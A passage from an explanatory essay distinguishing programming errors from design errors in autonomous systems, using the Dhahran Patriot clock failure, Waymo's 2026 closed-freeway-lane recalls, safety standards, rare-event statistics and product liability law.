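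The evidence available at the time might have led a reader to a different diagnosis, that the software could not understand hand signals at all. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo filed in May, probably about the same collision, although the day is blacked out. The car stopped at a junction in Austin where police were directing traffic, then went ahead after the cross-traffic had cleared. An officer had directed another car into the junction, and the two cars collided as the Waymo car was slowing to yield. Nobody reported an injury. The report does not mention that the Waymo car lost sight of an officer.

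Crash reports have the opposite weakness to the robot records. They describe what happened on the road but seldom what the software measured, and sorting an error requires both. Even a company that has both may decline to say which kind of error occurred. In its NHTSA filing about freeway construction zones, Waymo cited a wrong priority "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

### The clock at Dhahran

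On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery stationed there to intercept such missiles failed to do so. In a 1992 report, the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as 1/3 has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers had to cut it off. The nearest value it could store from below was

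838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.099999905

so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. That is 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, and

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After the radar first detected a missile, the software predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only a limited window around that point. An error in the time moved the window. The General Accounting Office put the shift after 100 hours at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At that speed, the shift grows as follows:

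| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time | Shift of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.027 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

By then the Scud was outside the window, so the battery did not track it.

Restarting the computer would have set the error back to zero. The designers expected crews to move a Patriot battery often, so they assumed it would run for only a few hours at a time. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that technical specialists already knew about the timing error and had written a correction. They did not treat the correction as urgent, because they doubted that crews would keep the computer running for so long.

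The answers to the three questions conflict for Dhahran. The list of anticipated situations included an incoming Scud, but not one arriving after the system had run for 100 hours without a restart. That is a different situation because the system's own state is part of it. Somebody had considered long running times and dismissed them, but the situation was still unanticipated in the sense used here. This makes Dhahran a design error, yet the smallest change needed was a more precise value for 0.1, which looks like the repair of a coding slip.

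The Dhahran failure is best described as a design error, because the designers wrongly assumed that crews would restart the computer often. Programmers could repair it with a small change to the code, but all computers round numbers, and a rounding error is a mistake only if it grows too large for the job. After four hours, the window would have shifted by about 27 metres. If crews had restarted the computer as often as the designers expected, the software might have served for years without giving anyone reason to call the rounding a mistake.

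### Every missing situation as a missing line of code

A sceptic could use Dhahran to argue that there is only one kind of error. If a better constant would have saved the soldiers, and a fifth row in the table would have kept the delivery robot out of the concrete, then an unanticipated situation is just one that nobody has written code for yet.

This is often true of repairs, since a programmer can usually add a test and a response for a situation once somebody has described it. But the two kinds of error take different work to find beforehand. Checking the robot's four rows reveals the bad braking distance but not that concrete is missing.

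Handling some missing situations also takes more than code. A fifth row would not help a robot whose camera cannot tell wet concrete from pavement. The robot needs a new sensor or information from someone who knows the building site. Finding design errors still requires different methods from finding programming errors, even when the repairs look alike.

### Every wrong rule as a design decision

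One can also argue that wrong rules are design errors, and that only coding slips are true programming errors. Before anyone wrote the code, people decided that Waymo's cars should avoid blocking buses and how to rank that rule against waiting, and these were design decisions. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety.

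This is partly a disagreement about words, since many engineers use "design" for everything that comes before coding. Wrong rules, like the bad braking distance, are kept separate because designers can find them by checking against what they already know, whereas finding a false assumption requires information they don't yet have.

The objection does hold for rules that cover many cases at once. The rule that gave all narrow objects a low collision penalty counts as wrong, because its author knew that steel bollards exist and a reviewer could have pointed one out. But one could equally say that the author failed to anticipate bollards. The same problem arises with the size threshold that filtered out a small watch and with Waymo's ranking of its rules.

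In such cases it helps to ask how far outside the team someone would have had to go to find the missing fact. The braking distance was in the team's own documents. Anyone who had walked down a street could have told the team about the bollard. The fuel icing suspected in the Heathrow accident may not have been known to anyone. The distinction is clear at both ends of this scale but blurred in the middle, so two careful investigators can classify the bollard case differently without either having made a mistake.

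### Organisations and interactions

A more far-reaching criticism is that accidents do not come from single errors. In his normal accidents theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents inevitable. Ding explains that these systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that are hard to understand, and tightly coupled, so a small mishap spreads quickly. Complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who know the system, while tight coupling requires central control, and no organisation can fully provide both.

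Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Ding points to an earlier cause, the way armed forces buy software. Contractors often fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence, so operators comment on the system only when large changes have become too expensive. This can leave them with confusing controls, hide dangers they could have pointed out, and make known problems hard to fix.

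Ding uses Dhahran as an illustration. The accident was not "normal", since specialists understood the cause and had a correction. Ding blames the distance between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, which explains well why the assumption about running times survived. Ding also holds that a better culture and structure within the Army could not have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because the error would have stayed small without new software if the Army had told its crews to restart the computer every few hours.

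These accounts explain why people make errors and why the errors go uncorrected, whereas the distinction between programming errors and design errors concerns how an error leads to the wrong action. An investigator of the Dhahran failure needs both, because the rounding and the running time explain why the radar searched 687 metres from the right place, while the purchasing system explains why nobody had told the programmers how crews used the battery.

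The distinction between programming and design errors can also cover many interaction failures, because a component's domain assumptions include assumptions about other components and about people. On 12 January 2026, the Waymo car acted on a remote worker's wrong answer. This was dangerous because the car's designers had relied on such answers being right. Ariane 5's main computer processed diagnostic data as flight data because its designers had assumed that the measuring unit would send only flight data. Both were design errors, since the designers had made a false assumption about another part of the system.

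But the critics are right that naming an error does not explain an accident. An accident may involve several programming errors and several design errors, as well as lapses by people, as at Tempe.

Perrow's argument also implies a limit on what reviewers can achieve by searching for false assumptions. Ding describes a false alarm in 1979, when US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. A reviewer might think of either event alone, but a system with 1,000 possible minor faults has 499,500 pairs of them. Checking every pair for one minute would take one person about four years of full-time work, without covering combinations of three.

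## Finding missing situations, and repairing what is found

Designers cannot check every pair of minor faults in a large system, let alone every situation it might meet, so they have to choose where to look. The specification is a poor place to start because it omits the situations they failed to anticipate. Engineers often measure how thorough their tests are by *coverage*, the share of specified cases that the tests include. The delivery robot's table has eight combinations of pedestrian, red light and obstacle, and a tester who tries all eight reaches 100 per cent coverage. If the designers had forgotten red lights, the table would have only four combinations, and a tester could reach 100 per cent by trying those four, even though the robot would cross roads on red.

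To reveal an omission, a test needs an input that is not on the list and a standard of success that is not in the specification. Suppose a tester happens to send the robot over wet concrete. The robot meets its specification because it detects a grey, level surface and drives on, so it fails the test only if somebody also requires that it not sink.

### Methods that look for omissions

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. One widely used method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed and described with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, such as a route planner directing the robot's program and the program driving its motors. Then they take each command in the diagram and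 ask whether it could be dangerous:

- if the controller does not give it;
- if the controller gives it;
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they ask how each dangerous command could come about.

Applying the second question to the delivery robot, the analysts see that "drive on" is dangerous when the ground ahead cannot hold the robot. They then ask why the program might still give that command, and find that it assesses the ground only by colour and slope. They have found the false assumption without having to think of wet concrete. In another case, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer and moved off when the officer was hidden. The fourth question would have suited this case because the "stop" command ended too soon.

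Ladkin concedes that hazard analysis considers only what somebody anticipated. That limit still applies to STPA, but in a weaker form, because analysts have to think of soft ground as a danger but not of everything that makes ground soft. STPA would probably have helped less with the fuel icing suspected at Heathrow, since analysts could have asked how an engine might lose thrust and still not thought of icing.

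*Scenario generation* leaves more of the search to a computer. Testers choose features of the surroundings, such as the light, the weather and the speed of a pedestrian, and a program combines them in simulation. Ten features with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If that is too many, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. A search program can also make a scenario gradually harder until the simulated robot hits a person.

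However, the generator varies only the features it was programmed to vary, and the simulator has its own assumptions about the domain. If every grey surface in the simulator is firm, testing the robot on a million simulated streets will not reveal that it could sink into a soft grey surface.

A field trial can expose a robot to situations nobody thought of, such as wet concrete, but rare ones can take years to appear. Suppose again that a robot meets wet concrete on one trip in a million. Ten robots making 20 trips a day each would take 5,000 days on average, or nearly 14 years, to meet it. Developers of driverless cars can gather experience more cheaply by running the software in cars that people drive. The software doesn't control the car, and engineers look for moments when it would have acted differently from the driver.

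A large fleet in service encounters rare situations much sooner than a trial does, but it exposes members of the public to the risk. A robot that stops and asks for help leaves a record of the problem, but if it mistakes wet concrete for a clear path, its log shows a clear path until the wheels stop turning. A company that reviews only the cases its software flagged will therefore miss many misclassifications, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs only partly reduce this problem. Complaints, police reports and unexpected wheel slip are valuable because they don't depend on how the software classified the scene.

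### How two standards divide the work

Carmakers use two international standards that separate faults in a system from shortcomings in its intended behaviour. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction is a departure from the intended design, so the standard covers both a broken chip and a coding error.

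ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a provisional version in 2019, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, a subject known as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). In the standard, a *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in the specification, or a technical limit of the system, that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency. The delivery robot's inability to sense firm ground is a functional insufficiency, and wet concrete is a triggering condition. The robot could work for years despite the insufficiency if it never encountered wet concrete.

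The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 doesn't match the one between programming errors and design errors. A coding slip falls under ISO 26262. A wrong rule, such as a braking distance of 0.2 metres, is a shortcoming in the specification, so it falls under ISO 21448, as most design errors do. If a company has separate teams apply the two standards, its programming errors may therefore be divided between the teams.

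ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: dry, firm pavement | Area 2: ice that the designers know about and have not yet dealt with |
| Unknown | Area 4: a new kind of paving that the robot happens to handle well | Area 3: wet concrete |

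Hazard analysis and trials move scenarios from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and repairs move them from area 2 to area 1 (known and not hazardous). Searching also turns up scenarios from area 4 (unknown and not hazardous), which need no repair, but developers cannot tell whether a scenario belongs to area 3 or area 4 until they have found it. A careless repair can move a scenario from area 1 back to area 2.

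Because no manufacturer can show that area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) is empty, ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers therefore have to set a criterion for acceptable risk and decide how much testing would show that they meet it. In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that extends this kind of reasoning to shortcomings in training data.

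### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often new kinds of situation will appear. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a company has recorded *N* encounters and sorted them into types, and that *N*₁ of the types have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

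*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

This is because any one of the *N* encounters, had it come last, would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record. That is true of *N*₁ of them.

Suppose the delivery company records every occasion when something unusual is in a robot's way:

| Encounters recorded | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
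| 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |

The chance falls by a factor of 33, although the number of types seen once keeps growing. A large fleet with 2,000 such encounters a day will still meet about two new types on an average day, even when the chance is only 0.09 per cent.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that the world stays the same, so it may fail when the company expands to a city with snow. It also depends on how finely somebody sorts encounters into types. If "bin" and "bin on its side" count as one type, fewer types appear only once and the estimate falls, though the robot is no safer. The estimate gives the chance of meeting a new type, whether harmful or harmless, so it covers areas 3 and 4 together.

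In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues asked how much driving is enough to encounter every type of scenario. They treated this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must open to get a complete set of cards. If there are *n* equally common types, the average is *n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) encounters, or about 519 for 100 types. But if one of the 100 types turns up only once in a million encounters, the average is at least a million, however quickly the other 99 appear.

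A different calculation applies when a particular event, such as a collision, has not happened. If its chance in each trial is *p*, the chance that it never happens in *N* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record. For small *p* the answer is about 3/*N*, known as the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

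If the delivery robots complete 30,000 trips without a collision, their makers can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 3 in 30,000 trips, or 1 in 10,000. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day could still have one collision a day. Kalra and Paddock of RAND made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

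Strictly, the count restarts whenever the software changes. Engineers can argue that an update left most of the behaviour unchanged, but that is an assumption.

### Long tails of rare cases

Finding and fixing situations one by one works well if a few of them cause most failures. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argues that most failures in driving may instead come from a very large number of situations, each extremely rare, in which case a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough.

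In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In both, developers test for a billion miles and perfectly repair everything that goes wrong.

In the first world they meet each kind of surprise about ten times and fix nearly all of them. In the second they also meet about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and fixing them removes only 1 per cent of the kinds. The average distance between surprises there rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

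Developers who count only surprises per mile cannot distinguish the two worlds. If they also record what each surprise was, they can use the Good–Turing estimate to get some idea of which world they are in. After a billion miles, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero in the first world and about 99 per cent in the second.

The argument is strongest if every kind of situation needs its own repair. But a rule such as "slow down when the lane markings and the cones disagree" might cover thousands of kinds at once, including many that nobody has encountered. Koopman therefore recommends collecting rare cases and also building cars that can detect and cope with new situations. In practice, the number of situations each repair covers is what matters, and that is hard to judge until the system encounters the next one.

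### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes are an unusually well-documented example. The company began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. The first recorded entry into a closed construction zone came on 11 April 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, which Waymo filed in June and amended on 2 July. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The zones were planned in advance, and the cars did not recognise the signs.

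Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken measures to improve its awareness of freeway closures and its response to them. Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off closed lanes and entered active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, described a car that sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

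On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation (recall 26E035). According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first cause would be a programming error, since a car that recognises a closed lane should not enter it merely to avoid a lesser hazard. The second is a recognition failure, and probably a design error if the training or the rules had not provided for zones that looked like these. Because of the "and/or", it is unclear how many of the 13 listed entries had each cause, and Waymo left the separate field for the cause blank.

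The 17 June version of Waymo's report described the remedy only in general terms, but the July amendment was more specific. New software improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and make more remote assistance available.

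The repair addressed both causes in the filing and added a fallback for when the car's assessment was uncertain. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Public rides returned more slowly, beginning in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

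Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers reports from the next recall filing. On 6 November, Waymo changed its scope of operation to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction, bringing the total to 11, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the Burlingame cars would be a different group from the three on 9 November.

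The patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 were creating a "traffic break", in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that workers can clear something from the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one encountered after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway. The Waymo car tried to get past. A repair that taught the cars to recognise construction equipment would not have covered this situation, because police can effectively close a freeway lane without cones or signs.

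On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the department noted that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will remain until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

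Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

### Whether the repair covered the class

Cars still entered closed freeway lanes after the June repair, so it did not cover the whole class, though it may have helped. The 13 entries listed in the spring fell within 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May, and the 11 listed in the autumn fell within 40 days. These totals don't show whether the risk per closure changed, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. If they passed five times as many in the autumn, the rate of entries per closure fell by about 80 per cent.

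The cars may also have gone a long time without an incident after the repair, but that would have been weak evidence. Suppose they passed 300 closures between the return to freeways and the end of September without entering any. By the rule of three, the rate of entry could still have been as high as 3/300, or 1 per cent, which would produce 11 entries in the next 1,100 closures. Even this bound is too low if the closures were not independent. Three hundred passes through ten construction sites are closer to ten trials than to 300, because identical software is likely to repeat a mistake at the same arrangement of signs or cones. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in April, and seven did on one day in May.

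Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from them. It also says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that, by the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

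That record is a good reason to keep the cars on ordinary streets, where the DMV still allows them. But it is weak evidence about closed lanes, because situations that make up a tiny share of the driving barely affect an average. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, 100 of them in closed lanes, and each of those 100 miles is ten times as dangerous as any other. They would raise the fleet's average risk by only 0.09 per cent, even though the workers in those lanes would face the tenfold risk.

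The filings suggest that recognition remained the main difficulty. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The quoted words omit the priority given to other hazards, which the June description listed first. The June software may have fixed the priorities but left cases in which the car misread the cones, though the November description is too short to confirm this.

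Koopman has suggested why recognition might be hard to repair. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he told The Verge that Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since moving to "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context. A car can normally drive through a gap between two objects. A network trained on the gaps in May's closures may or may not learn that a line of cones closes every gap along it.

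This is an outsider's diagnosis, and Waymo has not confirmed it, but it suggests holding some cases back to check a repair. Engineers could build the repair from the April and May closures, then test it on closures they had not used, with different cones, spacing and signs. The makers of the delivery robot could do the same with 20 soft surfaces, using ten to develop the repair and ten to test it. If the robot passed all ten tests, the failure rate on similar surfaces could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Passing would therefore not prove the robot safe, but a single failure would show that the repair had covered only the known instances.

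### Correcting, adding and narrowing

Waymo used three kinds of repair in the course of the year, and each relies on something different:

| Repair | Waymo's use of it | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a response | Rank construction zones above other freeway hazards | The car recognises the zone | The car takes the closed lane for an open one |
| Add a situation, or recognise it more widely | Improve the recognition of construction zones | The new test covers the zones still to come | The next closure looks different |
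| Narrow the operational design domain | Take the cars off freeways | The company knows where the boundary is and can keep the cars inside it | The situation also occurs inside the boundary |

Correcting a response is usually the quickest permanent repair, because the engineers already know which situation they are dealing with. On 6 November, Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to police directing traffic, almost two weeks before it filed the recall for that defect. But a correction can be incomplete, as the continued school-bus violations suggest.

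Adding a situation takes longer and can introduce new errors, because every new test can produce false alarms. The June software slows a car that may be in a construction zone. If it reacts to a few cones left on the hard shoulder, the car slows needlessly in traffic moving at 65 mph. Engineers can make the test stricter to avoid this, but then it will miss more real zones.

Speed also limits how much a person can help. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delays in remote assistance are a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 94 metres in three seconds. The extra remote assistance in the June remedy could therefore do more for a car that had already slowed down inside a zone than for one about to enter it.

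Narrowing the domain is the only one of the three that works before anyone understands the cause. How well it works depends on where the boundary lies. On 6 November, Waymo tried to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. This presumably required knowing which lanes were closed or likely to be, and that information was incomplete or out of date often enough for three cars to enter closed lanes on 9 November. Removing freeways altogether requires only a map of the freeways, which rarely changes. By contrast, the limits Waymo set after the San Antonio flood depended partly on the weather.

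A clear boundary reduces service. Passengers have to take slower routes, and Waymo gathers less experience of the situations it needs to learn about. Testing with specialists behind the wheel, ready to brake, recovers part of that experience.

Hogan expects the remaining problems to be solved one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive. This may work if most of the trouble comes from a manageable number of situations, or if each repair covers many situations. It would take far too long in the second imaginary world, which has 100,000 kinds of surprise. Hogan also raises a case in which police close a street and direct a robotaxi onto a highway that it is not allowed to use. A boundary on a map cannot deal with this, so a car that Waymo keeps off freeways still needs a response for when it ends up on one.

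## What the distinction means for responsibility

The distinction between programming errors and design errors seems to offer a simple rule for deciding who is responsible when an autonomous system injures someone. Under this rule, whoever wrote the wrong response is at fault for a programming error, but nobody is at fault for a design error, because nobody could have planned for a situation that nobody foresaw.

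The first half of this argument wrongly treats every mistake as carelessness. The operator who entered the wrong signs for the satellite Hitomi had neither a manual nor training for the job. Careful programmers also make mistakes, which is why companies test their work. The fault may lie with whoever organised the work and the checks or, if both were reasonable, perhaps with nobody.

The second half depends on confusing "unforeseen" with "unforeseeable". A situation is unforeseen if the designers did not think of it, and unforeseeable if they could not have thought of it even with reasonable effort. The delivery robot's designers did not foresee wet concrete, but any roadworker could have told them about it. Designers who foresaw a situation and left it out cannot use this excuse at all.

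### How much a designer should foresee

Foreseeability has a long history in tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. Scherer (2016) explains in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* that an injured person in the United States must show that the defendant's conduct was the "legal cause" of the injury. Courts came to hold that a defendant's conduct was not the legal cause of an injury the defendant could not have foreseen. Many states have since dropped this test and consider more generally whether the defendant created or increased the risk.

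Where foreseeability still matters, liability depends largely on how generally one describes the event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the vapour exploded, burning one of them badly. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but still held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a paraffin lamp might burn a child.

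By the same reasoning, the robot's designers only had to foresee that a robot which assesses ground by its colour and slope will eventually drive onto ground that cannot hold it. They did not have to foresee wet concrete specifically.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. When nobody has thought of a situation, the precaution is to search for missing situations. Suppose a hazard analysis would cost the robot company £20,000, and an omission will cause £50,000 of harm if it isn't found. If the analysis has an even chance of finding the omission, it is worth £25,000, and the company would be careless to skip it. If the chance is 1 in 10, the analysis is worth only £5,000 as a way of finding that omission. Wet concrete probably resembles the first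 case, and the fuel icing suspected at Heathrow may resemble the second.

Scherer argues that machine learning makes foresight harder, because a learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it experiences after it leaves its designers. This is a serious difficulty if a machine keeps learning on its own, but less so if the company trains and tests the software and then sends the same version to every machine, since the company then controls what the machines have learned. The company may still be unable to predict a particular mistake, but it can expect the machines to make some.

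### Three kinds of defect in US law

Injured people can also sue a manufacturer over a defective product. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, set out three kinds of defect in its 1998 restatement of US product liability law:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care.
- A *design defect* exists if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe.
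- A *failure to warn* exists if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks, and their omission makes the product not reasonably safe.

The legal term "design defect" is broader than "design error". It covers a wrong rule as well as most false assumptions about the world.

A coding slip is hard to classify as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A manufacturing defect is usually a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch, and can be found by comparing that unit with the others. If a programmer types 0.2 metres instead of 2, every robot in the fleet has the same flaw, so there is no sound one for comparison. A court could treat the specification as the intended design and find a manufacturing defect in every robot that departs from it, or it could treat the released code as the design and find that the robots were built as intended but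 the design is defective.

| Error in the delivery robot | Likely category | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody types 0.2 metres for 2 | Manufacturing or design defect | The code departs from the specification, or 2 metres was a reasonable alternative |
| The specification gives 0.2 metres | Design defect | A longer braking distance was a reasonable alternative |
| The robot takes a crouching child for a fixed obstacle | Design defect | The risk was foreseeable, and a wider test for people was a reasonable alternative |
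| The maker knows about wet concrete but does not tell the company that plans the routes | Failure to warn | A warning would have reduced the risk |

The choice of category may not change the result for the slip, because 2 metres is plainly a reasonable alternative to 0.2, but it does change the evidence the injured person needs. A learned system fits the first category even less well, because nobody has written down the intended response to each situation.

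The reasonable-alternative-design test is similar to looking for the smallest change that would have prevented an accident, but courts also weigh the change's cost and any new dangers it would have created. A court would probably not consider a ground-testing probe reasonable, because it would slow every delivery so much. Giving the route planner a weekly list of building sites would be cheap. Some states instead let a claimant show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, at least in cases that ordinary consumers can judge.

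The test counts only foreseeable risks, so it helps a manufacturer most when the situation was unforeseeable. It gives little help to somebody injured by a learned system if the only plausible alternative is a different set of training data, because the claimant might have to train another network to show that the alternative would have worked.

### Whether ordinary negligence law can cope

Several American legal scholars think existing law will be unable to handle this kind of difficulty. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin think the complexity of automated vehicles will confound the usual analysis, as experts dispute what technology one could reasonably expect, and they propose dropping the question of fault. David Vladeck has suggested that the companies involved share liability when nobody can establish what went wrong.

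Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, replies that a court does not have to find the faulty line of code. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", an old rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident and its circumstances. Casey points out that nobody understands exactly how a driver's brain decides to turn left, yet courts judge drivers by their conduct. They can judge a robot the same way, and with better evidence, because it records its surroundings in detail.

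Casey's main precedent is a series of lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated by themselves. The claimants could not identify the precise software error, even after extensive investigations. An Oklahoma jury nevertheless awarded $3 million, and Toyota moved to settle hundreds of related cases. This is good evidence that a claimant can win without finding the error, but it doesn't show that a claimant can win without an expensive investigation.

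The other evidence comes from California, where companies reported 120 accidents involving automated vehicles between January 2014 and September 2018. The automated system was in control in 86 of them. None of the 86 went to trial, and Casey found no significant dispute over fault in any. But the automated system was at fault in only two, and many of the others were simple cases, such as a human driver rear-ending a stationary car, so the record contains very few of the accidents that worry Abraham and Rabin.

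One of the 86 shows how the argument would work in a harder case. In December 2017 a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes at 12 mph, then returned to its original lane and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police report blamed Nilsson, who sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. To decide such a claim, a court would need to know where the vehicles were and how they moved, but not whether the software had no provision for a motorcyclist moving into the gap or had the wrong response to it.

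A strength of Casey's approach is therefore that it makes the distinction between programming and design errors unnecessary in many cases. It works best where a careful human driver would obviously have done better. It works less well for rare situations, because an accident implies negligence only if such accidents do not normally happen without it. The inference is weakest when the manufacturer has the strongest case that nobody foresaw the situation. For example, if steam from a broken pipe blinds the delivery robot and it rolls into somebody, a court may reasonably wonder whether a careful manufacturer would also have failed to anticipate the steam.

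### The EU's new directive

In the European Union, a manufacturer's liability largely no longer depends on fault. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Without the correction, neither law would have covered products launched on 9 December.

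A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning. The recitals explain the purpose of the rules. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, they provide that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning.

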